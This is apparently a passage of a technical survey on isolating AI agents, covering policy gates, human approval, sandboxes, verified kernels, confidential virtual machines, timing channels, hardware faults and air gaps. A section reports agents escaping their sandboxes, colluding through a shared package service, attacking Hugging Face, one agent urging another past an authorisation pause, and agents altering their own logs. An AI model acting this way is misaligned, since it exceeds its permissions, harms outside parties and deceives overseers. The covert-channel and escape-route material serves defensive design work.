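Checking a rule takes almost no time when the rule and the data it needs are on the same machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) measured 0.008 to 0.026 milliseconds for a local decision, far less than the time needed by a design that must consult a cloud registry. Pathak and Jain's system took a median of 127 milliseconds to act on a violation, compared with 340 milliseconds for a central gateway, which was also a single point of failure.

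Gates slow down when many requests arrive together. With 20 requests at a time, Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel answered 99% of them within 497 milliseconds. It met a 10-millisecond limit in a separate test on the production machine, but it performed worse in a brief trial with 100 requests at a time.

Logging can add to the wait. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, each log entry depends on the one before it, so requests have to queue if the system signs every entry before returning a decision. Signing later is faster, but new entries lack the signature's protection against tampering until they are signed, so Oswal and Cadeddu treat the timing as a security decision.

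A single task can also need many messages between components. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to answer questions about investment portfolios and check trades against a fund's rules. When a manager asked for the carbon intensity of a portfolio with four companies, the agent needed 27 messages to answer, counting each request and each reply as one. These included messages to look up how to calculate the figure, compute it for each company and combine the results.

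Across seven questions, the number ranged from 5, when the agent declined a question about share prices, for which it had no data, to 41, when it compared two years.

The carbon question used seven components, each in its own container (an isolated software package). If each component worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, the chain would be available 99.3% of the time, or down for about 61 hours a year. The more exchanges a question needs, the more likely a slow one is to affect the user. If 1% of exchanges are slow, independently of each other, about 24% of questions with 27 exchanges will include at least one slow exchange.

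These calculations overstate what separation adds, because a unified agent would also have to call the model and the data services. The task took 27 exchanges, but Yu and colleagues didn't build a unified version or measure performance, so it's unclear how many of those exchanges separation caused. Every question was answered in under a minute.

They recommend physically separating components that need different credentials, levels of trust, capacity or update schedules, and running the others together. Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell a separated control system, found that connecting an agent to it takes several times as much code as running the agent ungoverned, though most of that code is reusable. They consider checks inside the agent's process sufficient if the agent's actions are few and fixed, it stays within one trust domain, and no outsider will need proof of what it did.

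### Waiting for a person

In Yu and colleagues' system, a trade that breaks the fund's rules waits until a second person approves an exception. That person needs the right permission and can't be the one who submitted the trade. In all three test runs of such a trade, the agent finished its work and the trade remained on hold.

In one of Jing's tests, an unattended agent asked to be allowed outside its sandbox, and the system refused because there was no way to ask a person.

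If q is the share of requests that need approval and h is the chance that somebody answers in time, then a share q(1 − h) of requests fails for lack of an answer. A hardened agent can lose requests this way too. On Jing's ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of calls when its only safeguard was a system prompt. If an owner answered 90% of those confirmation requests in time, 2.8% of all requests would fail, about nine times the loss from having three components in series.

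The 99.9% availability in the table of approval rules is realistic for a server but not for a person. If each manager can answer 60% of the time, a rule requiring both of two managers makes approval available only 36% of the time. Requiring any two of three raises that to 65%, and requiring either of two raises it to 84%. These figures assume that each manager's availability is independent of the others', but managers in the same office tend to sleep and take holidays at the same times.

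A longer time limit lets more legitimate requests succeed. A five-minute limit makes little sense for a bill due in two weeks, but the system should recheck an old approval before paying.

### The Simplex architecture

For some machines, refusing to act is itself dangerous. If the controller of an upright pendulum stops sending commands, the pendulum falls. The Simplex architecture handles this by switching to a simpler controller that engineers trust. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

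- a high-performance controller, here a neural network, which normally runs the machine but has no safety guarantee;
- a safe controller, which does less but behaves predictably;
- a safety monitor, which decides which of them is in control.

In tests of the design on a pendulum and a small rover, the network ran in one virtual machine and the safety functions in another, with both virtual machines on the same circuit board.

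The pendulum's monitor works with its *region of attraction*, the set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller can bring it back to balance. Nesti and colleagues approximate part of this region with an ellipsoid,

R = {x : xᵀPx < 1},

where x contains two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that they calculate in advance. When xᵀPx reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller. It gives control back to the network only when the value falls below 0.1, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

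The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. A full cycle that included the network took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest finished 0.024 milliseconds before the deadline. The monitor checks that the network's output is fresh, so if the network misses a deadline, the safe controller can take over and keep the pendulum upright.

One bad command could still push the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state before allowing each command. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because of limited time and computing resources. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the recoverable region and never saw this failure in their experiments.

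The rover drives along a corridor and measures distances with a laser. Its control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller issued a stop command within one cycle. The separation caused almost no delay, since more than 99% of test messages made the round trip between the two virtual machines in 10 microseconds or less.

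In a simulated attack, the researchers raised the maximum speed the network could request from 1 to 2 metres per second. The safe controller limited the effect of the attack by slowing the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course without stopping.

The rover also had drawbacks like those of a separated agent. After a safety stop, a person had to give confirmation before the network could drive again. The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They also had to divide the sensors, ports and processor cores between the two virtual machines, which made design and testing harder.

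### When a software agent has a safe fallback

A software agent can use the same idea if a simpler program can take over from the state the agent left. For the email assistant, that program could pay only regular bills, to accounts on the owner's list and within their usual amounts, and notify her about everything else. Most of her bills would still get paid while the planner was unavailable.

The fallback needs information that the failed component can't corrupt. The rover's safe controller uses the laser but not the camera. The assistant's fallback would likewise have to get a bill's amount from somewhere other than the reader's form. An attacker may also be able to trigger the fallback, so its permissions have to be safe no matter when it runs.

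No fallback can reliably undo a payment to a thief or an email that gives a secret to a stranger. For these, the check has to come before the action, and the fallback is to hold the action, though holding a payment is safe only until the bill is due.

Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing it or never starting. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and its gate becomes unavailable partway through, some records may be in both databases or in neither. Yu and colleagues list compensating actions, which reverse earlier steps, as one way to recover. The designer has to write those actions in advance and authorize the fallback to carry them out even when the agent can't act.

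An agent that does open-ended work, such as answering a complaint or repairing a program, may have no simple substitute. The fallback is then a person, who may take hours to respond.

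## Why software isolation falls short of physical isolation

The separated email assistant protects its owner only if the reader, planner, policy gate and payer affect one another solely through the messages the designer intended. If all four run on one computer, software has to keep them apart. In 1981, the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a standard for such software. A *separation kernel* should make each component behave as if it ran on its own machine, connected to the others only by known communication lines. Its developers should also be able to prove that no other channel exists.

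Rushby proposed separation kernels as a simpler alternative to the large security kernels of the time, which were hard to build and harder to verify. Aircraft manufacturers now use a variant to run several functions on one processor. In 2007, the US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in hostile environments, and the first product met them in 2008. The agency withdrew the requirements in 2011, explaining that a kernel meeting them did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system containing it would protect national security information. Even if a kernel blocks all communication outside the planned channels, one of those channels may carry information it shouldn't.

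### What a verified kernel guarantees

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can defeat every boundary it enforces. Heiser (2020) estimates in *The seL4 Microkernel* that the Linux kernel, at about 20 million lines of code, contains tens of thousands of bugs. seL4, a kernel that Heiser's group developed, has about 10,000 lines, which is small enough to verify by mathematical proof. Developers can configure it as a separation kernel.

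The proof starts from a specification, a mathematical description of everything the kernel may do. The group proved that the kernel's C program can't do anything else. Automatic tools then proved that the compiled program, the binary that actually runs, is a correct translation of the C, so a faulty or malicious compiler can't add a back door. In symbols,

behaviours of the binary ⊆ behaviours of the C program ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.

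Further proofs show that if a system meets the specification and is correctly configured, no component can read or change data without permission, or stop another component from using resources it is entitled to.

The proofs assume that the hardware works as expected, that the specification means what its authors think it means, and that the proof-checking software is correct. Heiser worries least about the checker, because its core is small and has checked many other proofs. The proofs also don't cover timing. They rule out hidden channels that use stored data, but as of 2020 they didn't rule out those that use the timing of events.

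A microkernel such as seL4 leaves out most of what an agent needs. File systems, network software and device drivers have to run as separate programs, which somebody has to write or adapt from another system. In return, a break-in to one of these programs is confined to that program. Heiser's group estimated that this structure would have eliminated 29% of known critical Linux compromises and reduced another 55% to below critical severity. A developer can also run all of Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which is probably what a coding agent would need, but seL4's proof then covers only the isolation around Linux and not Linux itself.

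### From processes to dedicated machines

Few agents run on a verified kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts the sandboxes people use instead by where the boundary is: in a kernel the agent shares with the rest of the machine, in a programming language's runtime, or around a separate kernel. The table covers the most relevant levels, roughly in order of how much isolation they provide.

| Level | What the components still share | What the owner has to trust | Main cost |
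|---|---|---|---|
| Process or separate user account | Kernel, processor, memory, administrator, network services | The kernel and its permission settings | The agent can't freely change the system |
| Container | The same | The kernel, the container software and its settings | Preparing images, slower starts |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor, memory, administrator, network services | The host's kernel, virtualisation software and firmware | Memory and upkeep for a second operating system |
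| Confidential virtual machine | Processor, memory chips, the host's scheduling, network services | The processor, its firmware and the supervising software | Special hardware, slower data transfer |
| Dedicated machine | Often the administrator, updates and network services | Whoever manages both machines, and the connection between them | A whole machine for each component |

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for ordinary Linux processes. The kernel enforces rules that the owner can set in advance, such as which folders a program may read. A small supervisor decides cases that depend on what the program tries to do, such as where it tries to connect. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, the supervisor and the software that runs the agent, and they exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. Within those limits, a sandbox can be effective, as it was against the disguised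 commands in Jing's tests.

Process sandboxes are attractive because they start quickly. In Wang and Zheng's comparison, their sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds, a small virtual machine in about 100 and a Docker container in about 300. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, it would wait about 9 seconds of every minute if each command needed a fresh container, compared with about a fifth of a second for the process sandbox.

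A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine's files, network and other processes, and limits the resources they use, but the processes still share the host's kernel. The strength of a container also depends heavily on its settings. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) notes that shared folders, extra privileges or access to the container software's control service can all expose the host.

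A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware, and a hypervisor on the host creates and isolates it. Nagashima's system, KVM-Agent, gives the agent full administrator rights inside a replaceable Ubuntu virtual machine, while the owner keeps control of the host. The agent can install a compiler or repair a broken package without asking, which it couldn't do from a restricted user account. However, the virtual machine uses memory, takes time to start, and gives the owner a second operating system to maintain.

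As with any sandbox, the agent can misuse a password or token that the owner puts inside. With administrator rights, it can also switch off the virtual machine's own firewall, so the host or the network has to enforce any network limit meant to survive a hijacking. For convenience, KVM-Agent shares the host's clipboard, which can expose whatever the owner last copied. Nagashima judged the feature worth the risk. Deleting a compromised machine doesn't cancel the tokens an attacker has already stolen from it.

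Nagashima compares the options by argument rather than measured attacks, and explicitly doesn't rank them by security. For many users, the main problem isn't which isolation level they choose but that they use no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one.

### Airlock and the untrusted host

Whoever controls the host of an ordinary virtual machine controls everything inside it. A *confidential* virtual machine uses processor features to keep its memory private even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidential virtual machines to separate an agent from its supervisor.

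The agent runs in the first virtual machine, which has no usable network connection or disk of its own. Every request to open a file or contact a server goes to a supervisor in the second, which checks the owner's policy, carries out permitted requests and keeps a log. Real passwords and keys stay in the second machine. The agent gets fake ones, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones when it sends an approved request. The supervisor is both policy gate and executor, and a hardware boundary separates it from the agent.

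Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the agent's whole virtual machine, including its kernel, and may also control the host. The owner still has to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervising machine. A check called attestation lets an outsider confirm which software each virtual machine started with, but it can't show whether anyone has compromised that software since.

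Airlock protects against unauthorised actions, but its guarantee does not cover several threats. Someone with physical access to the computer may be able to attack the hardware. The agent can misuse a service the policy allows. Airlock also does not guarantee availability. The host still decides when each virtual machine runs, so a malicious host can stop the assistant altogether.

Over 12 kinds of task, the average time rose modestly, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Work on the machine itself took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for a remote language model. Data throughput between the agent and its supervisor was 51% to 70% lower than when both ran in one virtual machine.

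Airlock can also copy its log to an outside ledger, which preserves earlier entries if an attacker later takes over the supervisor. Each new encrypted web connection must then wait until the ledger has recorded it. The wait added about a quarter of a second per connection and brought the average task to 95.0 seconds. The agent presumably also can't open such connections while the ledger is unreachable.

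These figures come from a development board that imitated the necessary processor features in software, because no commercial processor had them yet. The tests measured speed but not whether the agent's answers were correct. The argument for Airlock's security is based on its design, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those of other systems.

### Timing channels

Abdollahi and colleagues also accept that some hidden channels remain. Suppose the reader and the payer run in separate virtual machines on one processor. The reader's work may take slightly longer when the payer is busy, so a hijacked reader could learn something about the payer by timing itself. This is a *side channel*, a leak that the payer's designer didn't intend. Two compromised components can also cooperate through a *covert channel*, where one sends the other a message by alternating between busy and idle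 periods, without using any interface between them.

Noise from other programs slows such a channel down without closing it. Suppose a component can send r signals a second, each meaning 0 or 1, and the receiver misreads each one with probability e. If the errors are independent, the channel can carry at most

C = r × (1 − H(e)) bits per second, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

In an invented example with 100 signals a second and 10% of them misread, the limit is about 53 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 5 seconds. With 40% misread, the limit falls to about 2.9 bits a second, and the key takes about a minute and a half. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, where the receiver might as well guess. Limits on the planned interface aren't enough to prevent such leaks, because a typed form that carries 7 bits per message doesn't restrict a channel that bypasses it.

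An operator can reduce timing leaks by reserving processor cores for one component or clearing shared caches before another component runs, but both measures waste some of the machine's capacity. In 2020, Heiser called preventing timing leaks a major unsolved research problem. Six years later, Airlock removes some opportunities for these leaks, but its guarantee doesn't cover the rest.

For most agents, a hijacked reader can probably do harm far more easily by putting a false amount in its form than by using a timing channel. The channel matters more if the payer holds a bank token that works from anywhere, because a reader that learned the token and could get it to an attacker would let the attacker bypass the policy gate.

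### Hardware faults

seL4's proofs assume working hardware, and hardware sometimes fails by changing a single stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, although no program has written to it. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, tested what such faults do to CHERI, a processor design that attaches hardware-checked limits to every reference to memory. CHERI can stop many attacks that exploit programming errors, but only if the limits themselves are intact.

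In four attack scenarios, one or two precisely placed faults defeated CHERI's protection. Schreyer ran the tests in an emulator, which can place a fault exactly, so a real attacker would probably need more attempts. Every attack needed a fault to work, so CHERI still made the attacks harder than on an unprotected processor. CHERI's designers never claimed that it resists physical attacks.

Faults also happen by accident. Schreyer cites a Mozilla engineer who reported in 2024 that about 25,000 of roughly 470,000 crash reports in one week, about one in twenty, may have come from flipped bits. This share of crashes doesn't measure how often bits flip on a given computer. An accidental flip is also unlikely to hit the one bit that turns a refusal into an approval.

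Software can sometimes cause faults in the machine it runs on. If two components share memory chips, one may be able to corrupt data that it has no permission to write. Schreyer suggests using error-correcting memory for the critical data and performing important checks more than once. Putting the components on separate machines prevents one from corrupting the other's data in this way, though each machine can still suffer faults of its own.

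### A package service that connected isolated agents

The best-documented failure of agent isolation so far, in July 2026, depended on a shared network service. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities when agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Most agents weren't supposed to communicate with one another, and for some tasks they had no internet access. But the sandboxes could all reach the same internal service for software packages.

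Agents began leaving one another messages on that service, which was not intended for messaging. The service also had its own internet access for downloading packages, and it became a confused deputy when agents got it to make other connections for them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from that research organisation and one from Redwood Research, gives the fullest count. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As METR understands it, the developers of the package service didn't explicitly design it to keep users apart, and agents could leave messages there with only the basic permissions for installing packages.

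Prasakis distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with its host from its boundary with the network. The message board was a failure of the network boundary. If OpenAI had given each of the 1,200 agents its own physical computer but connected them all to the same package service, the agents could still have left messages there. The agents also exploited flaws in other shared systems and eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so stronger boundaries elsewhere might have limited the later damage.

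The agents' messages spread unauthorised goals as well as information, and agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. In one case, an agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead.

The shared service was also a risk to availability. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed. The repair closed particular flaws but left the agents connected to the same service, and by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. Another team had noticed the messages in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were.

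Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Nagashima warns that a log is not reliable evidence if an agent with administrator rights can write to it. Airlock keeps its log outside the agent's virtual machine for this reason.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) notes that this was one disclosed event with deliberately relaxed safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate how often isolation fails. It does show that isolation can fail against a capable system. OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree about the role of the package service, but they aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR also had to use unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the data, and the data didn't include some of the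 activity.

OpenAI says it is creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. It also plans network and access protections across its research systems and regular automated security tests (*Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). One way to remove this kind of channel would be to give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the approved packages. Somebody would have to keep the copies up to date, and an agent that needed a package outside the approved set would have to stop or ask for it.

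### What separate machines change

The owner of the email assistant could put the reader on one computer and everything else on another, connected by a cable that carries only the three-field form. A hijacked reader would then share no kernel or hypervisor with the payer, and it couldn't time the payer's use of a shared processor or disturb the payer's memory. Nagashima calls a dedicated machine a credible choice for anyone with spare hardware, because it removes the escape route from a virtual machine to its host and avoids the overhead of virtualisation.

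The reader can still send a false amount over the cable, or a malformed form that might trigger a bug in the program that receives it. It could also encode a message in the intervals between forms, so separate hardware doesn't remove every timing channel. Sending forms at fixed times would close most of this channel but would briefly delay each bill.

Physical separation also doesn't stop a hijacked reader from using credentials stored on its own machine, such as a bank token. Nagashima stresses that a separate machine restricts neither network actions nor the use of supplied secrets. Separation doesn't protect against common control either, because a company that can update both computers can still make the payment alone. Two computers of the same model may also share a firmware flaw, which an attacker could then exploit on both.

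Separate machines can help prevent one accidental failure from stopping both a system and its fallback. In the Simplex tests, the neural network and its fallback shared a circuit board, so a failure of the board's power supply would probably have stopped both. Giving the fallback its own board and power supply would remove that shared point of failure. But if a payment needs both machines, the extra one is another component whose failure can block the payment.

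Physical isolation costs more money and takes more effort than running virtual machines. Each component needs its own computer, which sits idle when the component does, whereas virtual machines can share one. If an attacker takes over a physical computer's operating system, the owner has to recover the computer from outside that system, but a host can replace a compromised virtual machine with a fresh one.

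### One-way links

An ordinary network cable carries data both ways, and software decides what may pass. A one-way link, or data diode, can physically carry data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software bug or stolen password can make it reply over that link.

What a one-way link protects depends on its direction. A power station can send readings to an office without giving anyone there a way to send commands back. A secret network can take in files without letting its own secrets out, but a malicious file can still get in. For the email assistant, a one-way link from the reader to the planner would stop the list of payees and account numbers from leaking back to the reader, which strangers can write to. It wouldn't stop a false amount, because the amount travels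 in the permitted direction.

A one-way link is also awkward to use, because the sender never learns whether its data arrived. Suppose a file consists of 1,000 packets and the link loses one packet in a thousand at random. The file arrives intact with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sending every packet twice raises this to about 99.9%, if the losses are independent, but uses twice the capacity. Error-correcting codes can achieve higher reliability with less extra capacity.

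A one-way link carries no replies, which hampers the work as well as the transmission. If the reader leaves out the due date, the planner can't request it. A one-way link between a planner and a gate would be worse, because the planner would never receive the gate's reason for refusing a request and couldn't use it to improve the plan.

### Air gaps

An air-gapped computer has no network connection. People carry data to and from it on removable media such as USB drives, or type it in. An attacker can't reach the machine over the internet, but can still use the drives and the people as channels. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, could spread on USB drives. Operators can scan each drive at a separate station or allow only certain file types, but this adds delay and can block legitimate files.

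Researchers have shown that malicious software on an air-gapped computer can leak small amounts of data through sound, heat or radio emissions. The attacker has to get the software onto the machine and have a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, so most owners have little reason to worry about this.

Most agents would be useless behind an air gap because their language model runs on somebody else's servers. The tasks in the Airlock tests needed about ten model calls each and took around a minute and a half. If staff carried a drive across the gap twice a day and each trip allowed one exchange with the model, ten calls would take five days.

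An owner can run a model locally instead. Nagashima, whose virtual machines support this, warns that limited hardware may restrict the choice of model and so the quality of the work. Models available for local use are open-weight, and some have resisted prompt injection far less well than the best closed models. An air gap limits what a hijacked model can do to the outside world, but a malicious document can still arrive on the drive and corrupt the results that go back.

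An air-gapped agent loses its live tools even if its model runs locally. The email assistant couldn't receive a new bill or contact the bank. A coding agent couldn't download a package that nobody had copied beforehand. An air gap suits jobs in which all the material is available at the start and a person can inspect the results at the end, such as analysing a fixed collection of documents.

Some owners could disconnect only the most dangerous part. An email assistant might pay routine bills online but need a signature for any payment above a set amount, with the signing key kept on an offline device that displays the payee and the sum. The owner would read the screen, approve the payment and carry the signature across. That takes minutes or hours, which hardly matters for a large bill due in two weeks. This arrangement protects the owner only if the bank refuses large payments without the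 signature, because otherwise the assistant could make them without her approval.

None of the studies described above ran the same agent under both software and physical isolation. Nagashima compared the two only in theory, Wang and Zheng measured the speed of a process sandbox against a container, and Abdollahi and colleagues compared one confidential virtual machine with two on a single board. A fair test would use the same agent, permissions and attacks on one shared machine and on several separate ones, and would count both completed tasks and unauthorised actions. The network services would also have to stay the same, because if moving an agent to its own computer cut it off from a shared package service, it would look safer for a reason unrelated to the hardware.
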